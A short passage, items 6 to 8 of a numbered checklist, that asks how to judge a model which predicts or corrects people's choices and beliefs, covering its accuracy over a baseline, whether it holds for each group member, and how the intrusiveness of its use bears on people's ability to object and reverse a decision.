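6. How often does the model predict individuals correctly, and how much better is that than guessing that they will keep their present choices? Did the tests cover beliefs as central as the one it now corrects?
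7. If it speaks for a group, does its verdict hold under each member's beliefs, or only under an average or after leaving somebody out?
8. What will people do with the result? The more intrusive the use, the stronger the answers to the other questions need to be, and the easier it should be for the person to find out, object and reverse the decision.
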